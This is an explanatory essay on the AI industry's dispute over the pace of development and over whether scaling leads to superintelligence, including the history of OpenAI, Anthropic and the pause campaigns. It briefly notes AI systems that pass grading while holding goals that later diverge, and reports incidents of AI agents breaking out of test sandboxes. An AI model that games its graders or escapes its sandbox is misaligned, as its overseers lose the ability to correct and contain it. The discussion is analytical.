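# Accelerate or slow down: the dispute in the AI industry and the argument for going all-in on scaling

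## Superintelligence, scaling and two separate disagreements

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at intellectual work. The people who run and advise these companies disagree about how quickly to go and about whether today's method, training ever larger models with more data and computing power, will get them there. These are separate disagreements, and a person's position on one does not determine their position on the other, though the press and the public often treat them as a single quarrel between optimists and pessimists.

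### How a company trains a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). A training program compares this prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the parameters to make that word slightly more probable. It repeats this trillions of times. Researchers measure progress with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better. The parameters come to encode grammar, facts and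 computer code because these all help to predict text.

Developers use post-training to turn a text predictor into a good assistant. They do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also do much of their work on alignment at this stage, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. But a grader scores only behaviour, and a system can behave well under grading for reasons that later stop applying. Much of the worry about loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, starts from this problem.

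All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) defines scaling as continued growth in compute, model size and training data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives rough estimates of the trend. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms get the same result with about a third of the calculation. Together, these factors increase "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25). The uncertainties in the three factors also compound, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Spending is the factor a chief executive can most directly raise or cut, and it is usually what people mean when they say a company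 is betting on scaling.

The alternative to scaling is a paradigm shift. *Grounded Scaling* uses the term for both replacing and augmenting today's neural networks, for instance with world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Genewein and colleagues point out that people may recognise a new paradigm only once someone has run it at sufficient scale, so a company that rejects the present approach can still need a lot of compute. The disagreement over method is about whether scaling up the present approach is enough.

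### AGI and ASI

Genewein and colleagues use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. On this account, today's models lack generality. They already beat people at many things, though, so the first AGI would be superhuman in some respects from the start.

ASI (artificial superintelligence, or just superintelligence) is much further off than AGI. It has to be superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, which rules out AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays only the board game Go. It also has to outperform large organisations, not just individuals. If tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, an ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could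 otherwise build an ASI and hand it the problem.

Both definitions are based on the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Genewein and colleagues take from it the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, so the exact thresholds matter less than the large distance between AGI and ASI. They do not propose calculating the score for real systems.

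Others define superintelligence differently. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom defines it as intelligence vastly beyond our own in all relevant cognitive domains, and does not mention outperforming whole research fields. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, uses the word for a consumer product. He opened an earnings call by promising "personal superintelligence to billions of people", South (2026) reported in *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, considers even AGI too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation, according to Fortune (2025).

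A law against "superintelligence" might outlaw an assistant that books flights if it used Zuckerberg's definition. Under DeepMind's definition, the same law might not apply to anything built so far, unless it also covered work leading to superintelligence.

### What "slower" can mean

Acceleration is the view that AI capabilities should advance as fast as possible. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate of advance, and the word covers proposals with little else in common.

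The mildest restriction is pacing, which lets development continue only as fast as safety work can keep up. A pause temporarily stops some kind of training or release, and a proposal for a pause is vague unless it specifies which kind and what would end the pause. A conditional prohibition forbids a whole line of development until someone has met a stated condition, such as showing that it is safe. A permanent ban has no such condition.

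Pacing and a conditional prohibition can sound alike in a speech, but they put the burden of proof on opposite sides. If the evidence stays unclear, most versions of pacing let the work continue, perhaps slowly, until someone identifies a problem, while a conditional prohibition keeps the work stopped until someone makes the case for allowing it.

### Four positions

Crossing the question of speed with the question of method gives a simple grid, here with one well-known holder in each cell:

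| | Scale the present method | Develop another method |
|---|---|---|
| No common slowdown | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Yann LeCun (AMI Labs) |
| Slow down | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Yoshua Bengio (LawZero) |

Zuckerberg is spending as if he believes in scaling. The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned* put Meta's planned spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at up to $145 billion. It also quoted his AI chief, Alexandr Wang, who said the model then in training used ten times as much compute as the one before. When Meta presented its results in October, Zuckerberg said this investment was paying off and letting the company scale up its models, according to Diario UNO's *Meta superó previsiones con ganancias récord*.

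Zuckerberg's position on speed is less clear, but it is better described as opposition to a common slowdown than as support for going as fast as possible. He told NBC News in September that he saw no need for industry-wide coordination and that each laboratory should take whatever time it needs when it finds a problem, as reported in JawaPos' *Usai Tolak Perlambatan AI, Zuckerberg Salip Michael Dell sebagai Orang Terkaya Keempat* (2026). He argues that commercial incentives already make coordination unnecessary, because people will not use a product that fails to do what they want. That argument is about who should set the speed, and it is compatible with almost any speed. He also held back Muse, Meta's AI agent, for a few months over privacy and security, by his own account in Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*. But Meta already had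 a good version of Muse by then, so the delay is decent evidence that he will postpone a release and weak evidence about whether he would ever slow the training of the next model.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 to build AI on world models. He calls Silicon Valley "LLM-pilled", meaning it is too sure that scaling large language models (LLMs) will produce human-like intelligence. But in Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he allows that improving LLMs could be one path, though a slow one.

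His opposition to a slowdown is firmer. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried about the year's incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments, which he blamed on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. In Seoul on October 12, he flatly rejected calls to pace AI development, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and that progress will come gradually in many fields, so no AI with superhuman powers will suddenly appear.

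So LeCun's two answers are connected, because part of his case against slowing down is that the present method is weak. If his own company builds systems that plan and reason "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", as he hopes, he will no longer be able to make that argument. His case will then depend on gradual progress and on good safety standards, which he says would make AI development safer than building jet aircraft.

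Amodei holds the opposite combination of views. Anthropic trains Claude by the standard recipe, at very large scale, and in September 2026 he proposed that companies and governments coordinate to slow development while they put more safety measures in place. WOWO's *Zuckerberg says AI companies should set their own pace on safety* listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI among those who backed slowing down, and JawaPos added Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Most of the best-known people who build by scaling now say they want to go slower, which is the strongest evidence that the disagreements over scaling and pace are separate. The two positions are consistent, because people who expect scaling to work also expect dangerous capabilities to arrive soon.

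Bengio does not fit neatly into his cell of the grid. He fairly clearly favors slowing down, having signed an October 2025 statement for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. Forlini counts him among the two "godfathers" of AI who are deeply concerned about its risks. His nonprofit LawZero, launched in 2025, works on what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. But while LeCun objects to current methods because he thinks scaled-up language models will fall short, Bengio fears that agents trained in the present way will succeed and turn out to be uncontrollable. A large Scientist AI could use much of the industry's existing machinery.

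Some critics don't fit neatly anywhere in the grid. Haggstrom distinguishes people who find AI dangerous because it is not intelligent enough (it makes biased loan decisions or invents facts) from those who, like him, find it dangerous because it is rapidly becoming too intelligent. People worried about bias often share LeCun's low opinion of language models but still want strict regulation. Haggstrom used to hope the two groups of critics would form an alliance, but now doubts this is realistic because they disagree about what the technology is.

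### Build it safely, or don't build it

People who agree that superintelligence could be catastrophic are divided. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Max Tegmark, 2025) describes two camps. One holds that superintelligence is coming anyway, because of market competition or China, and that it would be better for a careful company or country to build it first. The other holds that racing towards it is the mistake, whoever wins.

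Tegmark, a physicist who campaigned for the October 2025 statement, used two public statements to distinguish those who would build superintelligence safely from those who would not race to build it. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The 2025 statement went further, calling for no superintelligence to be built until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. Tegmark says that he offered it to the chief executives of all the American frontier companies and that none signed. The first camp also tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the second tends to want binding standards like those for medicines, which companies may not sell until independent experts have approved them.

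However, people can refuse to sign without wanting to race. One commenter under the post, apparently from OpenAI, objected that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what counts as working on it rather than on AI in general, and that a prohibition would push development into secrecy. Another, who leaned towards building it safely, thought that advocates of a ban had no serious plan for a treaty broader than any now in force. This commenter also doubted that humanity gets only one attempt, since systems just short of superintelligence should teach us a lot about it.

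Other readers complained that Tegmark's split hides the difference between "never build it" and "not until it is safe". The reply was that both groups are asking for a halt today and can argue about lifting it once they have one. That seems right for the next few years of campaigning. It is less convincing as a description of what people want, because the two groups would disagree about measures that make superintelligence permanently impossible.

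The form of pacing that Amodei proposed in September 2026 falls between Tegmark's camps. Amodei partly accepts Tegmark's complaint about the race but keeps superintelligence as the goal.

### Two hard cases

Anthropic calls for a slowdown while training some of the most capable models in the world. Its June 2026 report, *When AI Builds Itself*, said that the world would do well to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Haggstrom points out that, contrary to the headlines, the report did not call for a pause. It rejected a pause by Anthropic alone, on the ground that competitors with weaker safety standards would catch up.

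Anthropic wants a rule that would slow down every AI company, but it keeps developing AI while there is no such rule. These positions are consistent, just as a country can favour disarmament treaties and keep its weapons until the others sign. However, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic sincerely wants a common slowdown or merely likes to be seen wanting one, because it would behave identically in either case until somebody offered it a workable agreement. Haggstrom argues that we can take the warning seriously without settling the question of motive, because many researchers with no stake in Anthropic share it. That leaves open whether Anthropic would accept a slowdown that made it lose its lead.

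The opposite case is a company that doubts scaling but still pursues superintelligence. AMI Labs comes close, but LeCun speaks of human-level intelligence, plans products for factories and health care along the way, and says that none of this will happen next year. A clearer example is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started in 2024 with superintelligence as its only intended product. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. His company therefore fits in the "another method" column. Its row is harder to choose, because the company promised in its founding announcement to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. That promise combines acceleration with pacing and does not settle which gives way when they conflict.

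Some proposals for slowing down might also fail to slow such a company. A pause on releases would barely affect it, because it intends to release nothing until the end. A limit on compute might not constrain it either if the new method needed much less compute, and Genewein and colleagues think that the compute needs of an undiscovered paradigm are hard to predict. The two disagreements are separate, but a slowdown designed around scaling works only while people build AI by scaling.

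## How the divide formed, 2017 to 2025

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Ten years later, Tegmark attributed much the same reasoning to the people who want to race to superintelligence safely.

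When Sam Altman and his co-founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, they did not yet know how much its work would cost. Altman and Greg Brockman, later OpenAI's president, had planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk told them to announce $1 billion because the smaller figure would sound hopeless, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024).

### OpenAI's founders work out the price

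Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, came to put more weight on computing power between 2016 and 2017, according to emails published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). In February 2016, he told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that such ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of machines were worth having but mattered less. By June 2017, he was attributing 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly.

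His reason was a change in how laboratories could use large clusters. A laboratory could once use a large cluster to run many experiments side by side, but not to run a single large one any faster, so a university group could keep up with Google. Then several groups learned to use hundreds of processors for one experiment, which could be a hundred times bigger than a single machine could run in similar time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

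In July 2017, he turned this into a general argument. Researchers, he wrote, make their breakthroughs with models that take seven to ten days to train. If a run takes longer, they lose track of what they were doing, and if it is shorter, they use a bigger model. The speed of the hardware therefore limits which ideas they can discover. He admitted that several key ideas for AGI were still missing, such as how a system could use what it had learned about one thing to learn another. But he argued that people would find them given enough hardware, just as physicists would quickly figure out how the universe works if they had a big enough particle accelerator.

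This early form of the all-in argument rests on a reading of history, without measuring how much progress a given amount of compute would produce. Sutskever's forecasts were also uneven. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and he thought AGI could ultimately run on less than $10 billion of hardware, about a fifteenth of what Meta planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

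$10 billion was far beyond what donors would give. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. In August 2017, an OpenAI program beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step, which the founders had agreed was to form a company that could take investment. He had already seen another reason in China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Brockman replied with a three-stage path that ended in a government project, and he wrote two question marks for its date.

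The plan stalled over control. Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that his terms could create one. Musk broke off the talks, proposed in January 2018 that Tesla absorb OpenAI, and left the next month. In December 2018 he wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

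An email from Brockman in January 2018 contains both sides of the later dispute. He wanted custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, and he reported that investors were much keener than donors. He also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". One person could then hold both views with little difficulty, because OpenAI had nothing dangerous to release and little money to lose.

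In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which capped investors' returns and answered to the nonprofit's board. A 2022 draft message to Musk said the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish to defend itself against Musk, who accuses it of betraying a charity. He testified in 2026 that he knew of the early for-profit talks but that Altman had assured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. The jury found that he had sued too late, so it never decided whether he was right (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's choice of emails makes little difference to the main point here, because the people who fell out over control all thought they needed billions of dollars.

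### GPT-3 and the departure to Anthropic

OpenAI's founders decided to buy a great deal of compute before they knew what to run on it. In 2017 and 2018, Sutskever and Brockman thought the best path to AGI was self-play, in which programs improve by competing against copies of themselves. Language was a smaller project. In December 2018, Altman told Musk he hoped the language work would produce short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the following year.

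GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, changed priorities. It had nearly the same design as GPT-2 from the year before, but over a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. It could also do new things without further training. If a user typed a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, GPT-3 would often continue the pattern correctly. OpenAI's researchers had just published the first scaling laws for language models, formulas that predict how much a model's text prediction improves with more compute.

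In 2017, Sutskever argued that large experiments would help clever people have ideas. GPT-3 suggested that a laboratory could get new abilities by paying for a bigger version of an old idea, which is much easier to budget for than finding a new one. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, before this evidence existed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later told the court that the company's investment was a "calculated risk", according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*. After GPT-3, the risk looked much smaller, and scaling became a strategy other companies could copy.

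Some of the people who had produced this evidence then left OpenAI. According to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026), Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had helped build the GPT models, came to think in 2020 that Altman was putting speed before safety. They quit with about 15 colleagues and founded Anthropic. The group included Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown, who had led the papers on scaling laws and GPT-3. Amodei has since denied that he left over the Microsoft deal or selling products. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said the disagreement was over how to do these things.

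The first big split in the industry was between people who agreed that scaling worked. Anthropic's founders were worried partly because they had seen the scaling curves. They decided to build frontier models themselves, reasoning that a company can find and fix the dangers of the most capable systems only if it has them. The drawback is that this put a second well-funded company in the race. Vox reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, thinks Anthropic will probably get everyone killed.

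### The letter for a six-month pause

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that March, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Tegmark leads, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

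The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell (co-author of a standard AI textbook), the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

No major laboratory announced a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same month he signed the letter. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

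The proposal was also hard to apply in practice. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so nobody outside the company could tell which training runs would count as "more powerful than GPT-4". The limit would also have held back the leader most, since its competitors could keep training until they caught up.

The letter failed to stop anything, but it made "pause" the standard word for a demand that few prominent people had made before. Within weeks, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI, a protest group that still campaigns for a pause. The statement on extinction risk that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed that May did not include a call to stop anything.

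### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's manifesto

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out with evidence how to do the most good. Many of its members had come to see AI as a threat to human survival, and Anthropic's founders had close ties to it. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, started an opposing movement with a few online friends in 2022, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Its name, effective accelerationism or e/acc, was a joke at effective altruism's expense. Forbes revealed Verdon's identity in December 2023, when he was running a start-up that designed AI hardware.

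Verdon's argument starts from thermodynamics. Living things capture energy and use it up, and on one theory of life's origins, matter tends to arrange itself to do this more effectively. Verdon sees intelligence, and then civilisation, as increasingly effective ways of doing it. He concludes that the growth of intelligence continues a tendency of the universe, and that people who try to stop it will lose to people who don't. He also argues that nobody can plan such a process from above, that competition will correct mistakes better than a committee could, and that the real danger is a few people gaining central control of AI.

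The argument is weak where it moves from what the universe tends to do to what we should help it do. Rivers tend to flood, but we still build dams to prevent it. The movement's early writing, quoted by Vox, also argued from evolution that we would never have existed if our ancestors had feared the species that branched off from them. That is true, but it isn't very reassuring, because most of those ancestral species are extinct and we would now be in their position.

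In its mainstream form, Vox says, accelerationism combines great optimism about AI with a libertarian dislike of regulation. Its best argument is that safety rules could protect the companies that ask for them from competition, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can easily pay for safety tests and compliance staff and a start-up can't. Large laboratories can also use talk of existential danger as an excuse for keeping their work secret. This could all be right even if AI is dangerous, in which case it is a reason to write the rules differently for small companies. Investors who oppose regulation also have interests of their own, as Vox points out, and rarely mention them.

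In October 2023, Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and has invested in OpenAI, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that slowing AI would cost lives and called the resulting preventable deaths "a form of murder". He listed existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle among the ideas he considered enemies. His list of "patron saints" began with Beff Jezos.

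The manifesto added little to the argument. It mattered because a famous investor had adopted the position of some pseudonymous accounts and described the other side as enemies of progress. "Decel" and "doomer" became common insults in Silicon Valley. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that November with "d/acc", the idea of speeding up defensive technologies in particular. The lasting result was political spending. Accelerationists, including top OpenAI investors, have put $100 million into Leading the Future, a political action committee that backs candidates who want federal law to override state AI rules. Anthropic has given $20 million to a rival committee.

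### The firing and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, a month after the manifesto, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board in doing its job. The other directors were Sutskever, Brockman, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. The board's statement contained no complaint about safety or speed.

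Many people nevertheless took it for a coup by board members who wanted AI development to slow down, and they had decent grounds. Toner and McCauley had links to effective altruism, and Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared the launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Sutskever was co-leading a team on controlling superintelligence. The board soon replaced its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, who had publicly said that AI development should slow down. The remaining directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, as Sutskever later confirmed in court.

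But Shear himself said when he took the job that he had checked, and that the board had not fired Altman over a specific disagreement on safety. The law firm WilmerHale read over 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI released, it found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or "the pace of development". It also found that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

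The review is not fully independent evidence, because OpenAI's new board commissioned it and published only a summary. But the directors who fired Altman mostly agree with its account. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases lied outright, and that the board learned about ChatGPT's release on Twitter, according to Fortune (2024). In a partial transcript, *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she also says that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he claimed to have no financial interest in the company.

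Much more came out at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Toner cited "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and, at the board's request, had gathered evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a 52-page document. Altman told the court that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. The jury did not have to decide whom to believe.

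Murati is perhaps the most useful witness, because she wanted Altman to stay. She still said that he was "creating chaos" and told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, who now works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that nobody had consulted it about the release of ChatGPT.

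Altman's critics, his supporters and OpenAI's own review roughly agree, so the popular reading is probably wrong about the motive. Safety was still a reason the directors wanted the truth. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said she had come to doubt that the nonprofit was really overseeing the company just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. If the board ever wanted to slow the company down, it would need to be able to find out what the company was doing.

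Altman's firing was reversed in less than a week. Microsoft offered to hire him, Brockman and anyone who followed them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever told the court that he signed it to save the company from destruction. On November 21, the board agreed to take Altman back, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit controlled the company on paper and, by OpenAI's own description, could cancel the equity. But it could not stop the staff from leaving for Microsoft, which had enough computers and was ready to hire them.

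Sutskever left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Accelerationists, a less formal faction, remembered the episode as a failed coup by "decels", regardless of what the directors had intended. People who wanted to slow AI down had to admit that one of the strongest checks any AI company had written into its structure had failed the first time a board seriously tried to use it, which made voluntary restraint harder to believe in.

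### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried again with a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and "strong public buy-in". Tegmark uses this statement to tell his two camps apart.

Unlike the 2023 pause letter, whose time limit and named model both went out of date, the statement has no time limit and calls for a ban on a kind of system that nobody has built. A company could therefore go on selling and improving its present products for some time before the ban affected it. These differences made the statement easier to sign. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark responds to the complaint that superintelligence has no agreed definition by saying that legislators usually settle definitions after there is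 agreement that some ban is needed.

The signatories had little else in common. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter while he worked at Google, joined them. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. Other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 100,000 members of the public followed. Musk, who had signed the pause letter, did not sign.

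The second condition was the more controversial one among people who already worry about AI. One commenter under Tegmark's post said he would happily have signed the first half alone. He listed good things he said the public had opposed, including the smallpox vaccine and seat belts, and did not want to settle a critical question by a vote. Another replied that the condition requires only some way for humanity to have a say, and that people could have valid reasons for not wanting superintelligence even if it were safe. The comparison with vaccines and seat belts is weak because individuals could not opt out of superintelligence once it existed.

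A third commenter doubted that the statement needed a law behind it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed to hold off on some recombinant DNA experiments, and consensus and moral pressure were enough to make the agreement work. But those biologists were mostly academics, and waiting is harder for AI companies because they have investors.

Tegmark reported that an employee of one of the top companies would have signed the statement but feared for his career. The commenter apparently from OpenAI, who had objected to the statement, assured colleagues that signing it would not harm them. Tegmark invited anyone worried about the consequences to write to him and promise to sign once five or ten others from the same company had signed.

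## The argument for going all-in on scaling

In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that AI might well be a bubble and that Meta would keep building anyway. "Misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, he said (Molla, *Zuckerberg*), but he thought the risk of building too slowly was higher. If a company plans for superintelligence in five years and it turns out to be possible in three, he argued, the company will be out of position for what he expects to be the most important technology in history. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that he also acknowledged Meta would survive if the bet failed.

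Zuckerberg's remark is one step in a longer argument that few people state in full. Put together from the people who defend its parts, it has five premises:

1. Superintelligence is attainable and would be enormously valuable.
2. Scaling the present method is the surest way to get there.
3. The breakthroughs still missing appear only at a scale that a partial commitment never reaches.
4. Arriving late costs a company far more than overspending.
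5. People can work out how to control these systems along the way.

The conclusion is that a company that wants superintelligence should put everything it can into scaling.

### Who defends the premises

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, makes the boldest claims about the value of superintelligence (ASI). He expects it to be 10,000 times smarter than the smartest person alive, and told shareholders "I think I was born to realize ASI", according to Fortune (2024). It isn't clear what 10,000 times smarter means. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, is more specific. In a 2025 speech summarised in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he said AGI would free people from 80% of routine work and ASI would create "super scientists" and "super engineers". If anything like these predictions is possible, the value is hard to dispute.

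Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for scaling in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that compute and algorithms were each improving about threefold a year, or tenfold together, which is close to the later estimate by Genewein and colleagues. He added gains from "unhobbling", or removing limits that stop a model from using what it already knows, for instance by turning a chatbot into an agent. He expected another jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Hundreds of millions of AI systems doing AI research could then, he argued, compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

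Wu's road map also ends with systems that improve themselves, after phases of general intelligence and autonomous action (TechNode, 2025). Both men therefore expect scaling to produce machines that find whatever ideas people have missed. Some of Aschenbrenner's nearer-term forecasts have held up well. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits him with predicting that electrical power would become the main constraint and that models would master a benchmark of very hard science questions within a generation or two. Those successes lend some support to his trend lines, but they are much weaker evidence about the step from AGI to superintelligence.

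Sam Altman comes closest to stating the commitment premise. He wrote in 2025 that with 10 gigawatts of compute, "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer, and that with less, people might have to choose between a cure and a tutor for every student. The Decoder reported that he wants to build a "factory" that adds a gigawatt of computing infrastructure every week. Altman gives no reason to expect a cure at 10 gigawatts rather than at 1 or 1,000.

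The blog Astral Codex Ten gave a better reason in 2024, after reports that Altman wanted $7 trillion for chips. Each generation of models costs so much more than the last that at some point nobody could pay for the next one, unless the latest model was clever enough to make AI cheaper or the world economy much larger. A developer that stopped one generation short of that model would have paid for nearly everything without getting either benefit. The blog called this speculative, and its prices were guesses, but someone who accepts the reasoning might think a partial commitment is worse than none.

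Son compares his goal to the position of the big technology platforms, which benefit from a "winner takes all" dynamic, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025). Wu expects five or six global cloud platforms to dominate. Any estimate of how much a company would lose by being late depends heavily on which of these predictions it assumes.

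People who want to go fast argue less for the control premise than for their other premises. Aschenbrenner takes it more seriously than most. He thinks controlling systems smarter than people is an unsolved but probably solvable problem, and that developers should put far more resources into it.

### What the companies have committed

Aschenbrenner also predicted that big technology companies would "go all out", each investing many hundreds of billions of dollars, and that one would sell bonds on the same scale (quoted in Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). He has been roughly right about the investment. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together now expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

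The table compares his figures for each company's plans with its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure. The cash-flow figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relayed Financial Times reporting.

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
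| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

In the first nine months of the year, the four companies spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other fixed assets, almost all of the $498 billion their operations brought in. A year earlier, their operations had brought in $144 billion more than they spent on these assets, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Google and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares. Investors have started to object. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, its worst trading day ever, though slow growth in search advertising also contributed, as Chittum (2026) explained in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

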